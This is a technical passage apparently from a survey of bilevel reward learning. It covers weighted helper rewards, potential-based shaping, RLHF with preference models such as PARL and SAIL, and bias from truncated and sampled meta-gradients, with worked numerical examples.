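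They then made the helper reward harmful by giving −0.1 for those same pushes. Agents that received it unweighted did badly throughout training, as did agents trained with an existing method that converts any helper reward into potentials. With a free choice of force, explicit mapping recovered to 130 and both meta-gradient versions to about 180, roughly what PPO had achieved without a helper reward. With fixed choices, the meta-gradient versions beat plain PPO. The learned weights were negative, so the outer loop had turned the harmful reward into a helpful one.

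This is a lenient test, because the harmful reward contains the same information as the good one with the sign reversed, so a single number could correct it. When Hu and colleagues tried one weight for all states, the agent learned faster than with any of their three methods, with both the good and the harmful reward. Separate weights did better than the single weight only when the helper reward was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other.

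A helper reward drawn at random between −1 and 1 is harder to correct because it has no consistent error to reverse. All three methods did better than the alternatives, but when the agent chose from a fixed set of forces, they reached only about 150. PPO alone reached 170, so leaving out the helper reward would have worked better.

Some of the damage occurs while the outer loop is still learning the weights. When Hu and colleagues trained new policies with the finished weights from the harmful test, the policies learned much faster and ended up better than those trained with plain PPO.

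The experiments also included five MuJoCo tasks with a helper reward that favoured low torque, which conflicts with moving fast. On Hopper, the meta-gradient versions did far better than the other methods. The agents' torque fell at first and then rose, as expected if the outer loop needed time to detect that low torque was hurting extrinsic return.

### Blending rewards at the trained policy

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use a more flexible combination:

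r(s, a; η) = η₁(s, a) + η₂(s) rᵉˣ(s, a) + η₃(s) f(s, a)

The weights η₂ and η₃ control how much the extrinsic and helper rewards count in each state. The free term η₁ can supply a reward where both of those rewards are 0, which a weight alone cannot do.

BARFI also learns the inner loop's discount factor, and subtracts a penalty proportional to this factor from the outer objective. With a low discount factor, an agent considers little beyond the immediate reward, so it can earn a high extrinsic return only if the learned reward shows straight away which actions are good. The penalty therefore favours rewards that are easy to learn from, whereas the hypergradient of extrinsic return alone does not.

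BARFI computes the hypergradient by implicit differentiation. Let H be the Hessian with its sign reversed, so that it is positive at a maximum. BARFI approximates the inverse with a truncated series:

H⁻¹ ≈ c[I + (I − cH) + (I − cH)² + … + (I − cH)ⁿ]

Here I is the identity matrix and c is a small constant. Like the conjugate gradient method, the series needs only Hessian-vector products. In the experiments n was 5, which gives six terms, and c was 0.0005 or 0.001. The six terms give the same derivative as unrolling six gradient steps of size c at the trained policy, so BARFI is closer to unrolling with a short truncation window than one would expect from the implicit formula. With c = 0.0005, the series gives nearly equal weight to all directions with curvature well below about 300, whereas the true inverse would give much more weight to the flattest ones.

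The inner loop also does not fully converge. After each change to η, it makes 15 policy updates on stored episodes, starting from the previous policy. Gupta and colleagues argue that a small change in η should move the trained policy only slightly if the inner loop is regularised.

The experiments used good and bad helper rewards on two tasks. In CartPole, the good one gave 5 points for copying a controller known to balance the pole and −1 for any other action, and the bad one was its negative. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the extrinsic reward is 1 at the top. One helper reward favoured pushing in the direction of travel, which works well, and the other rewarded speed. The table shows average extrinsic return.

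| Task and helper reward | BARFI | Helper added directly | Helper used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| CartPole, bad | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar, good | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in every row. It lost a little performance when the helper reward was good, and in MountainCar the speed reward still hurt it somewhat.

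The CartPole helper rewards are mirror images, as in the tests by Hu and colleagues, but Gupta and colleagues also tried other kinds of error. In a grid world with 100 points at the goal, they added 50 points for entering the centre. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards circled the centre and never solved the task, while BARFI learned a negative weight for the centre bonus. In another grid, the helper reward was misleading near the start and useful near the goal, and the learned weights cancelled the misleading part. On HalfCheetah, ordinary training made no progress when they quadrupled the usual penalty for force, but agents trained with BARFI still learned to run.

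### Why the potentials failed

The guarantee of Ng and colleagues covers only potentials that depend only on the state, but in three of the table's four rows the potential depended on the action. The last column is therefore weaker evidence against potential-based shaping than it appears.

The cancellation that makes shaping work also explains the CartPole results. After the later terms cancel, the return that follows an action changes by −f(s, a). If the potential depends only on the state, this change is the same for every action. With the good CartPole advice, the right action loses 5 points and a wrong one gains 1, so using the advice as a potential reverses it. The bad advice is likewise reversed into good advice, which is why it gets the perfect score of 500.

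The speed reward in MountainCar depends only on the state, so the guarantee should apply, yet the agent never reached the top. Gupta and colleagues prove that a state potential does not change the expected policy gradient, so the agent still has to learn from a reward that it gets only at the top of the hill.

Such a potential can also make the gradient noisier. Suppose an episode lasts one step and every action earns 1. With a potential of 3 at the start and 0 at the end, the shaped reward is −2, which quadruples the variance of the update. A starting potential of 1 would make the shaped reward 0 and remove the noise. A bad potential can therefore slow learning considerably even though the best policy stays the same.

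### ExploRS: removing the policy gradient

ExploRS adds two terms to the extrinsic reward: a learned intrinsic reward and the exploration bonus described earlier. It has no designer's reward to weigh. The term of uncertain quality is instead the bonus, which leads agents to new states whether or not those states are worth visiting.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* derives an update for η that doesn't involve the gradient of the agent's policy. It replaces the real learner with a surrogate whose θ is a table with one score for every state and action. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Let μ(s, a) be how often the agent takes action a in state s, and let the advantage A(s, a) be how much the return after that action exceeds the policy's average in that state. The slope of the return with respect to the score for a in s is μ(s, a)A(s, a), so there is no gradient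 of a log-probability to compute.

For the surrogate, both factors of LIRPG's meta-gradient take this form, and their product becomes:

α Σ μ(s, a)² Aᵉˣ(s, a) ∇η Aⁱⁿ(s, a)

The sum is over all states and actions. ExploRS uses a version of the surrogate that includes only the immediate intrinsic reward, so Aⁱⁿ(s, a) is the intrinsic reward for an action minus its average over the policy's actions in that state. If an action led to more extrinsic return than the agent usually gets from that state, the outer loop raises the action's intrinsic reward relative to that of the other actions there.

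In the two-armed bandit with p = 0.5 and α = 1, the formula gives 0.125 for arm 1 and −0.125 for arm 2. These are twice LIRPG's values because the surrogate has a separate score for each arm and both scores change.

The update requires recorded episodes, the probabilities of the actions in them and an estimate of the average extrinsic return from each state. The agent can use any learning algorithm. But updating a table changes behaviour in each state separately, so the surrogate, unlike LIRPG, doesn't capture how one update changes a neural network's behaviour in many states.

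The faster learning mentioned earlier came from tests on a chain of states, a set of connected rooms and a line on which the agent needs a key, each with and without distracting states. The thesis also analyses simplified learners on the chain, with the bonus and the learned reward switched on separately and together. The rooms and the key task used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. Q-learning was tested only on the chain, so there is little evidence that the update suits other kinds of agent.

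### Protection and cost

Of these methods, only potential-based shaping has a guarantee, and it needs no outer loop. The guarantee holds even if the agent never receives an extrinsic reward, but it doesn't cover learning speed or advice about actions.

The learned weights of Hu and Gupta and their colleagues can handle advice about actions, but the outer loop can detect a bad helper reward only through its effect on the extrinsic return the agent collects. This is easy in Cartpole, because a badly trained agent soon drops the pole. But a misleading helper reward may keep the agent away from a goal it has never reached. As with LIRPG, the outer loop then has no signal to correct the weights, so they stay wrong.

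ExploRS reduces this risk by encouraging the agent to explore. Its bonus also fades by a fixed rule, so the outer loop doesn't need to detect that the bonus is harmful. With a starting value and scaling constant of 1, the bonus falls to 0.1 after 99 visits to a state. That works for a novelty bonus, but a designer's advice shouldn't necessarily lose influence because the agent has visited a state often.

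The computation for each outer update in Hu and colleagues' one-update meta-gradient grows in proportion to the batch size and to the combined number of policy and reward parameters. BARFI's computation is also proportional to the number of parameters, but its experiments took a total of 15 to 16 years of single-thread processor time. ExploRS mainly adds a value estimate and a table of visit counts.

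All three methods also change the reward while the agent is learning from it. To keep training stable, ExploRS updates the policy more often than it updates the intrinsic reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and concludes that the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stably the agent learns is still unresolved.

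### Successors since 2025

Some recent methods keep the learned weights but replace the gradient with a search. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does this for language models, which usually receive one reward for a whole response. Explanation methods estimate how much each token, or piece of text, contributed to that reward, and a learned set of weights combines the estimates into a reward for every token. The outer loop chooses the weights by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick which weights to try next. Bayesian optimisation is better suited to a handful of weights than to a separate weight for every state.

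*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses gradients again and lists reward shaping among its applications. It adds a learned reward to the original one and states a condition that was implicit in the earlier experiments: either the inner loop must have a single best policy, or all its best policies must earn the same extrinsic return. In the bandit, a weighted helper reward of −1 for the better arm would cancel that arm's extrinsic reward. Every policy would then be equally good for the inner loop, and the extrinsic return would depend on which one training produced.

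*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the outer objective. The inner loop trains a policy on a set of training environments, and the outer loop evaluates the shaped reward using a separate validation score. A helper reward that raises return only in the training environments would score well with the methods of Hu or Gupta and their colleagues, but it can score poorly on validation.

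## Human preferences as the outer objective

Most of the outer loops described so far are designed to raise extrinsic return, so someone must first specify an extrinsic reward. For many tasks nobody can do this, but people can still choose the better of two clips of an agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a reward function from such comparisons. In its bilevel form, the outer objective measures how well the learned reward predicts people's choices between clips produced by an agent trained on that reward.

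### From comparisons to rewards

The usual way to connect rewards to choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in a clip, and let R(τ; η) be the sum of the learned rewards along it. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers τ₀ to τ₁:

P(τ₀ ≻ τ₁) = exp R(τ₀; η) / [exp R(τ₀; η) + exp R(τ₁; η)]

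If the reward sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Sums of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't show whether every step should earn an extra point. That extra point can still change behaviour in tasks where the agent can end an episode early.

To fit the reward, let y be 1 if the person prefers τ₀ and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is

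f = y log P(τ₀ ≻ τ₁) + (1 − y) log P(τ₁ ≻ τ₀)

and its gradient simplifies to

∇η f = [y − P(τ₀ ≻ τ₁)] · [∇η R(τ₀; η) − ∇η R(τ₁; η)]

In the example, if the person picks the first clip, the first bracket is 0.27, and the update raises that clip's reward relative to the other's. If the person picks the second clip, the first bracket is −0.73. The model gave this choice a lower probability, so the correction is larger and in the opposite direction.

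### The part of the gradient that fixed labels leave out

Ordinary RLHF repeats three steps: train a policy on the current reward, collect comparisons of that policy's trajectories, and fit η to the comparisons. The third step treats the comparisons as fixed data. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, object that a different η would have trained a different policy, and people would then have compared different trajectories. They define the outer objective to include this effect:

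F(η) = E[f(τ₀, τ₁, y; η)], with τ₀ and τ₁ drawn from the trained policy θ*(η)

Since η now affects both the predictions and the trajectories, the gradient has two terms:

∇η F = E[∇η f] + E[f · (∇η log ρ(τ₀) + ∇η log ρ(τ₁))]

Here ρ(τ) is the probability that the trained policy produces τ. The first term is the usual reward-model gradient. The second comes from the same logarithm identity as the policy gradient. Neither the environment's dynamics nor how the person chooses between two given clips depends on η, so their gradients are zero. This leaves the sum of ∇η log πθ*(aₜ | sₜ) over the trajectory, which describes how the trained policy changes with the reward. PARL obtains this sum from the implicit function theorem.

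How much the second term matters depends on the outer objective. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, a designer decides where to put a workbench so that a robot arm uses less energy. The bench's position affects the arm's reward, but the energy used depends only on how the arm moves, so the first term is zero and the second is the entire gradient. When the outer objective is based on human preferences, the first term already improves the reward's predictions, and the second is a correction.

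The correction favours pairs of trajectories whose labels the reward predicts well, rather than directly favouring the behaviour that people prefer, and the two can differ. Suppose that, in the two-armed bandit with an entropy weight of 1, a person compares pairs of pulls from the trained policy. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with true rewards of 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2. If the pulls are of different arms, the person prefers arm 1 73% of the time. If they are of the same arm, the person is equally likely to prefer either pull.

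Suppose the learned rewards are already correct. They predict the labels as well as possible, so the first term is zero. The agent chooses arm 1 73% of the time, and the two pulls differ in 39% of comparisons. Raising arm 1's reward would make the agent choose it more often, which would reduce this share at a rate of 0.18 per unit of reward. The average log-likelihood is −0.58 when the pulls differ and −0.69 when they match, so the second term is −0.18 × 0.11, or −0.02. The outer loop therefore lowers arm 1's reward even though it was correct. It settles when the two arms' rewards differ by 0.80 instead of 1, and the agent then chooses the better arm only 69% of the time.

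Identical trajectories are rare in longer tasks, but near-ties become common as an agent's behaviour becomes more consistent, and their labels are also hard to predict. The effect comes from using the likelihood of the labels as the outer objective. An objective that scored behaviour directly, such as the robot arm's energy use, would not cause it.

### PARL's experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated two-legged walker and on a robot arm that had to open a door or press a button. A program, rather than people, compared clips using the task's true reward, with some mistakes and short-sightedness built in to make its choices more human. The researchers scored the agents on true return, averaged over five random seeds.

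The main baseline, PEBBLE, uses ordinary alternating training. It first explores without any reward and relabels stored experience when the learned reward changes. A second baseline added SURF, which supplements the labelled comparisons with unlabelled and artificially altered clips. A third agent trained on the true reward as a reference for what was achievable.

PARL came close to the reference agent's return and learned faster than both baselines. Chakraborty and colleagues reported an improvement of up to 63% in the number of samples needed to solve a task. After 500,000 environment steps, the PARL agent could open the door while the PEBBLE agent got stuck.

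All the methods used the same learning rates and optimiser, which makes the comparison fairer. However, the 63% is a best case. Chakraborty and colleagues also limited how much extra data SURF received, though they acknowledged that more data could improve SURF considerably. They used first-order approximations instead of the full calculation with second derivatives. The experiments therefore show that one complete algorithm beat another, but they do not isolate the effect of the second term or test the exact gradient in the derivation.

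*Meta-Reward-Net*, published in 2022, used bilevel optimisation to nest policy learning inside preference learning before PARL did, but it took the performance of the agent's Q-function as the target for learning the reward.

### Preference tests of later methods

The penalty methods described earlier avoid PARL's Hessian, and Shen and colleagues included RLHF among their test problems. Gaur and colleagues also ran preference experiments, but with a simplified version of their algorithm. They added a term to the reward-model loss that pushes the outer loop toward raising the value of the best policy, instead of solving the inner problem at every step. They left the full algorithm, which trains two policies, to future work.

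This affects how to interpret a later result by Saxena and colleagues, whose method, AHO, outperformed the penalty method on walking and running tasks. They took the two methods' shared settings from Gaur and colleagues' implementation, so their baseline may also have been the simplified version. They did not run PARL because the full Hessian would not have fit in their GPU's memory, although PARL's own experiments relied on approximations.

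AHO's experiment also departed from the two-term formula in how it chose comparisons. Saxena and colleagues trained three reward networks and asked for labels on pairs of clips the networks disagreed about. This is a sensible way to use a small number of labels, but the second term assumes that both trajectories are drawn at random from the trained policy. Selecting pairs by disagreement changes that distribution, which the formula does not account for.

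### The case for ordinary alternating training

Alternating training responds to the policy's effect on the data, but with a delay. If a new reward leads the agent into unfamiliar behaviour, the next round of comparisons covers that behaviour and the next fit can correct the reward. The second term is meant to account for this correction before the new labels arrive. It can do so only to a limited extent, because it is estimated from trajectories that the current policy produces. If the agent never shows some behaviour, no sampled comparison can reveal that the reward for it is wrong.

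The two terms also often agree. If the reward overrates something the agent does occasionally, people's labels contradict the reward's predictions there. The first term lowers the reward for that behaviour because the predictions were wrong, and the second lowers it because the agent's behaviour led to comparisons that the reward predicts badly. An outer loop with only the first term would still move in the right direction here.

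If the reward function can express people's preferences and there are enough varied comparisons, the first term is zero at the correct reward, whichever policy supplied the trajectories. Leaving out the second term then does no harm, and in the bandit it avoids an error. The second term is more likely to help when the reward function is too simple to match people's preferences everywhere, because the best fit then depends on which trajectories people compare. Training that alternates between the reward and the policy could swing between two rewards, each fitted to behaviour that the other produces. Including the policy's response in the gradient might prevent this.

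Engineers can also shorten the delay without changing the gradient. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) trains the 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model with offline, periodic and online versions of RLHF. The reward model starts from the same network as the policy, with a new output layer that produces a single number. In the online version, the policy's update always uses the latest reward parameters. The reward model and the policy still each have an ordinary update rule, and no gradient passes from one through the other.

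The second term is worth computing only if training with it beats alternating training given the same labels and a similar amount of computation. The evidence for this is weak, because neither PARL's comparison with PEBBLE nor AHO's comparison with a penalty method isolates the term's effect.

### Language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, each new token is an action, and the finished response is the trajectory. Clear examples of training a language model's reward or grader by differentiating through the policy's update are hard to find. The closest methods either merge reward learning and policy training into one loop or run them one after the other.

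*SAIL* (2024) merges them. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. RLHF usually penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model. With that penalty, the best policy has an explicit formula much like the Boltzmann policy, and rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = λ log[πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

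Here x is the prompt, y is now the response, πref is the reference model and λ is the weight on the penalty. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy parameters θ therefore replace η, and there is no longer any need to compute how θ* changes with η.

DPO still treats its comparisons as fixed. *SAIL* adds a gradient term for the policy's effect on the data. It has three versions, all of which use prompts from a dataset. In the first, the responses also come from the dataset, and the model judges them. In the second, the model writes and judges the responses. In the third, the model writes the responses and a previously trained reward model judges them. The engineer sets how often to use the new data and how much weight to give the added gradient.

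The main baseline was standard DPO. Iterative DPO collects new comparisons as training proceeds, which the paper describes as too costly to be practical at scale. But iterative DPO is the closest equivalent of alternating training. The method could outperform standard DPO because it uses newer data, even if the added gradient doesn't help.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, found that SAIL's objective lacks a property that would guarantee a single, well-defined optimum. They added a second penalty for moving away from a reference policy and proved that the new objective satisfies the PL condition if the parameters stay within a bounded region. They report that this version outperformed SAIL on MuJoCo tasks and in language-model alignment. The new version still has only one set of parameters, so it does not test whether a gradient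 through the policy can train a separate reward model.

In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) keeps a separate reward and trains in two consecutive phases, although the paper describes the method as bilevel, with RLHF in the inner loop. The first phase fits a shaping network with under a million parameters to preferred and rejected responses from 64 tasks. The second freezes that network and trains the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model on the original reward plus the shaping reward. The policy's performance never changes the shaping network, so this is ordinary reward fitting across many tasks.

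Chu compared it with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores several responses to the same prompt against each other, and with DAPO, a later method of the same kind. The shaped version also used GRPO. The table gives averages over three runs on tests of instruction-following (AlpacaEval and IFEval), dialogue (MT-Bench) and mathematics (MATH).

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score | MATH accuracy | IFEval accuracy |
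|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.3% | 8.58 | 44.5% | 74.8% |
| DAPO | 86.9% | 8.81 | 47.8% | 77.3% |
| GRPO with learned shaping | 90.8% | 9.14 | 53.4% | 81.2% |

Chu attributes the gains to better learning signals and claims that the shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because it approximates a difference of potentials. This does not hold for whole responses. Without discounting, the differences add up to the potential of the finished response minus the potential of the prompt. The potential of the finished response can vary between responses, so the shaping can change which response is best. If it were the same for every finished response, all responses to a prompt would receive the same bonus, which GRPO would cancel when comparing them. The gains must therefore come from changing what the model is rewarded for, which may be an improvement but is not guaranteed to be one.

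### Errors that the learned reward inherits

The outer loop learns what people want only from the outer objective, so it cannot detect mistakes in that objective. Random mistakes are the less harmful kind. In the earlier example, a person prefers the first clip 73% of the time. If that person presses the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, they choose the first clip only 68% of the time. The fitted difference in reward shrinks from 1 to 0.78, but the first clip still has the higher reward.

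A teacher's systematic mistakes can reverse the ranking of two clips. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a simulated teacher that gives earlier steps less weight. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one after it. A three-step clip with true rewards of 3, 0 and 0 then counts as 0.75, and a clip with 0, 0 and 1 counts as 1. An accurate teacher would prefer the first clip 88% of the time, but the short-sighted one prefers the second 56% of the time. More labels from this teacher would only give the outer loop stronger evidence for the wrong ranking.

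The second term does not protect against this, since it favours behaviour on which the reward and the labels agree, even if both are wrong. Convergence theorems don't protect against it either, because an algorithm can reach a nearly flat point of the outer loss just as efficiently when that loss misrepresents what people want. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly allows the preference model to be incorrect.

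In language-model training, a model may supply the preference labels. When *SAIL* uses a previously trained reward model as the judge, any bias in that model passes into the new policy. When the policy judges its own responses, its errors enter its training signal, and there are no new human labels to correct them.

Few measurements show how large these effects are in bilevel preference learning. PARL's simulated teachers made mistakes, but its learning curves don't separate the effect of each kind of mistake. AHO's teacher made no mistakes, so that experiment did not test labelling errors. The clearest measured case comes from outside preference learning. Metoyer's reward search, described earlier, selected a reward that encouraged a harmful shortcut because no agent could use the shortcut during the search.

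## Errors in truncated and sampled meta-gradients

An outer loop can follow the wrong gradient even when its objective is correct. It normally differentiates through only a few policy updates, so it misses effects of the reward that take longer to appear. It also tends to treat the agent's recorded experience as fixed, although a different reward would have led the agent to collect different experience.

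### What truncation drops

The recursion used for the lifetime method shows what gets lost. Let Sₖ be the derivative of θₖ with respect to η, or the policy's sensitivity to the reward. With g as the policy gradient on the learned reward and α as the step size, the recursion is:

Sₖ₊₁ = AₖSₖ + Bₖ, where Aₖ = I + α ∂g/∂θₖ and Bₖ = α ∂g/∂η

Bₖ is the reward's direct effect on update k, and Aₖ determines how much of the earlier effects remains afterwards. The starting policy does not depend on η, so S₀ = 0, and after three updates:

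S₃ = B₂ + A₂B₁ + A₂A₁B₀

A truncation window of 1 keeps only B₂, as LIRPG does, and a window of 2 also keeps A₂B₁. The program drops terms from earlier updates by treating the policy at the start of the window as a constant.

The error from truncation depends on how quickly the effects of past updates fade. Suppose a policy has one parameter, every update adds the same direct effect b, and past effects shrink by a factor a per update. The sensitivity then approaches b/(1 − a), and a window of N updates captures a share 1 − aᴺ of this long-run value. A window of 5 captures 41% of it when a = 0.9, but 5% when a = 0.99. Capturing 90% would take 22 updates in the first case and 230 in the second.

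The bandit with an entropy bonus behaved this way, with a = 0.75 for an entropy weight of 1 and a = 0.975 for a weight of 0.1. A smaller policy step size also brings a closer to 1, so a truncation window of the same length captures less of the meta-gradient.

### Shrinking and reversing the gradient

In these one-parameter examples, truncation shrinks the meta-gradient but cannot change its sign, because the meta-gradient is the slope of the outer objective multiplied by the sensitivity, and truncation only multiplies the sensitivity by a positive fraction. A larger outer step size can compensate for the smaller meta-gradient. The same is true of a policy with many parameters if all the effects have the same direction and fade at the same rate.

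Truncation can reverse the sign of the meta-gradient when a reward's harm appears quickly and its benefit builds slowly. Suppose each update under a higher η pushes two policy parameters up by 1. One makes the agent take risks, and the other represents a skill. With each update, half of any change to the risk parameter disappears, but only 1% of any change to the skill parameter does. Raising the risk parameter by 1 lowers the outer objective by 1, and raising the skill parameter by 1 increases it by 0.1.

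In the long run, a unit increase in η raises the risk parameter by 2 and the skill parameter by 100. The true derivative is therefore −2 + 10 = 8. With a window of 1 update, the estimate is −0.9, so the outer loop lowers η when it should raise it. With a window of 5 updates, the estimate is −1.45, which is further from the true value. The sign is wrong for every window shorter than 23 updates.

Past effects can also grow. In the two-armed bandit without an entropy bonus, suppose the learned reward is 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, and the step size is 1. The factor is then 1 + p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p is the probability of choosing arm 1. It is 1.096 at p = 0.2 and 0.904 at p = 0.8. The influence of early rewards therefore grows while the agent is switching to arm 1 and fades once it mostly chooses that arm.

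If the factors stay above 1, their product grows exponentially, and a longer window can make the gradient unusable. Metz, Freeman and colleagues found this pattern in several kinds of system in *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021). When they differentiated through a physics simulation of the Ant robot, the gradient's variance grew exponentially with the number of steps. When they differentiated through the training of a small image classifier, it grew modestly for some settings of the learned optimiser and exponentially for others. The exact derivative of a long training run can therefore be too noisy to follow, even when the average outcome changes smoothly with the parameters.

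### Short-horizon bias

The effect of truncation is well documented for learning rates. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied outer loops that choose a learning rate based on the loss after a limited number of updates. They found that these loops tended to choose learning rates that were much too small, and called this effect short-horizon bias.

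They analysed it with a quadratic loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Each update uses a noisy estimate of where the minimum lies. Lowering the learning rate immediately reduces the random movement in the steep directions, which lowers the loss. It also slows progress in the shallow directions, but the effect on the loss takes many updates to appear.

For example, a loss might have curvature 1 in a steep direction and 0.01 in a shallow one. The noise in the position of the minimum has variance 1 in the steep direction and 100 in the shallow one. Training starts about 0.3 from the optimum in the steep direction and 10 in the shallow one, so the loss is 0.55 above its minimum. The best learning rate for the next update alone is 0.1, while a rate of 1 would nearly double this excess loss. But after 220 updates at a rate of 0.1, the expected excess is still 0.35, compared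 with 0.04 after 200 updates at a rate of 1 followed by 20 at 0.1.

The bias in this model requires both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues showed that looking one step ahead is optimal if the updates have no noise, or if the curvature and the noise are the same in every direction. Neural network training usually has both noise and uneven curvature. In their neural network experiments, a horizon of 100 updates still produced learning rates multiple orders of magnitude too small. The outer loops ran long enough to optimise the short-horizon objective well, so the error came from the objective itself.

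A learning rate changes how quickly training approaches a solution but generally not which solution it approaches. Raghu, Lorraine and colleagues (2021) argue in *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* that short-horizon bias is less of a concern for parameters that do change the solution, such as the weights on different training tasks. The one-parameter example supports this. If a higher η moves the trained policy in a helpful direction, one update already moves it slightly that way. The truncated gradient is smaller than the full one, but both reach zero at the same point, where the outer objective is flat. With a learning rate, the short-horizon objective can have a different optimum from the full objective.

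Raghu and colleagues learned settings for pre-training, the stage before a model is fine-tuned on its final task. Their results did not depend much on how many fine-tuning updates they differentiated through, as long as there was at least one. On artificial problems, their approximation did about as well as differentiating through all of training. However, they used the implicit formula for the long pre-training stage and truncated only the short fine-tuning stage. The models also learned from fixed datasets, so their parameters did not affect which data they saw next.

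Learned rewards can change both the solution and the speed of learning. If the outer loop corrects a helper reward that makes an agent circle a bonus, the solution changes and the argument applies. If the reward encourages exploration or practice before the extrinsic reward appears, its main benefit is faster learning, much like that of a better learning rate. Many rewards that improve extrinsic return work this way. The sign reversal in the risk-and-skill example shows that when a policy has many parameters, the argument can fail even if the solution changes.

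### The sampling correction

Even a window covering the whole lifetime does not give the full gradient if the program treats the agent's data as fixed. The recursion for Sₖ describes how a different reward would have changed the updates made from the same experience. But a different reward would also have changed the earlier policies, and therefore the experience they collected.

In Random ABC, for instance, trying object A early reduces reward slightly at first but adds almost 7 points to the expected lifetime return. Suppose each unit increase in η raises the probability that the agent tries A by 0.2 and has no other effect. The true derivative of lifetime return is then about 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. If the data are held fixed, the derivative is 0, because η cannot change whether the agent tried A or what it learned.

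Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, examined the missing terms, which they call the sampling correction. For an episode τ that the agent plays after k updates and that earns a return R(τ), the full gradient is:

E[R(τ) (∇η log ρ(τ; θₖ) + Σⱼ<ₖ ∇η log ρ(Dⱼ; θⱼ))]

Here ρ is the probability of an episode or a batch of episodes under the given policy, and Dⱼ is the batch the agent collected before update j. Each gradient with respect to η passes through the policy parameters. The first term is the usual meta-gradient. The sum is the sampling correction, which credits earlier policies for the data they collected when a later policy gets a high return.

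Suppose the agent in the example tries A half the time. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if it tries A and −0.4 if it does not. Multiplying this derivative by the later return and averaging over the two cases gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 7 = 1.4, as required.

LIRPG and most other meta-gradient methods leave out this correction. Vuorio and colleagues knew of no truncated method that used it, but Zheng and colleagues' lifetime method partly does. Their method multiplies the gradient for each action by all the extrinsic reward that follows in the lifetime, including reward that the agent earns after later updates. Truncation still removes the effects of rewards from before the window.

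### Why larger batches add noise

With the sampling correction, a larger inner-loop batch makes the gradient noisier, although collecting more episodes before an update normally makes it less noisy. Any episode in the batch could have affected the later policy, so the correction multiplies the later return by the sum of all the episodes' log-probability gradients. If each episode's gradient has variance 1, the sum has variance 10 for a batch of 10 and 1,000 for a batch of 1,000.

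The policy update averages over the batch, so each episode has less influence in a larger batch, and that influence is harder to detect among the random variation from the other episodes. Averaging over more independent agents in the outer loop still reduces the noise but requires more simulation.

Vuorio and colleagues suggest multiplying the correction by a weight below 1, which reduces variance but introduces some bias. The usual alternative, subtracting an estimated value from the return, can also introduce bias. If the value function was trained on the same batch that the correction assigns credit to, its estimate depends on that batch, and subtracting it changes the average.

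### Comparing estimators on bandits

Vuorio and colleagues compared ways of estimating the meta-gradient on bandits with 30 arms. They drew the arms' mean rewards so that only about one in 30 exceeded 0.1, and the noise in each reward had a standard deviation of 2. The agent made 29 updates, each from ten pulls. The outer loop learned one learning rate for the first eight updates and another for the remaining 21.

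One experiment compared the estimators with finite differences, which directly measure how the return changes after a small change in the learning rates. Without truncation, the outer loop reached the same local optimum from nine starting points whether it used finite differences or the estimator with the sampling correction. When the correction was left out, the outer loop moved away from that optimum.

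They then measured bias and variance over a longer lifetime, using windows of up to 79 updates. Longer windows generally reduced the bias, though not necessarily at every step. Adding the sampling correction to a truncated gradient usually reduced the bias too, but increased it for some learning-rate settings. The correction uses the same truncated sensitivities as the rest of the gradient, so it can also contain errors.

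Only the full window with the full correction gave an unbiased gradient estimate. Its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of a one-update window without the correction, partly because the one-update gradient was about a tenth the size of the true gradient. For the same increase in variance, lengthening the window reduced bias more than increasing the weight on the correction.

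They also tested evolution strategies, which estimate the gradient from random perturbations instead of differentiating the updates. The program adds a small random change ε to η, runs the training, and records the outer objective F. With a pair of opposite changes, the estimate is:

ε[F(η + ε) − F(η − ε)]/(2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the perturbations, and the program averages over many pairs. If σ is 0.1 and F is 1.02 at η + 0.1 and 0.98 at η − 0.1, that pair gives an estimate of 0.2. Each perturbed run collects its own data, so the estimate accounts for how the reward affects the data without a separate correction.

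In the 79-update comparison, evolution strategies had lower variance than the unbiased meta-gradient. They estimate the gradient of a slightly smoothed objective, so they are slightly biased, and they need more simulation as the number of parameters in η grows. This is manageable for two learning rates but much less so for a reward network with 130,000 parameters.

### A grid world with changing rewards

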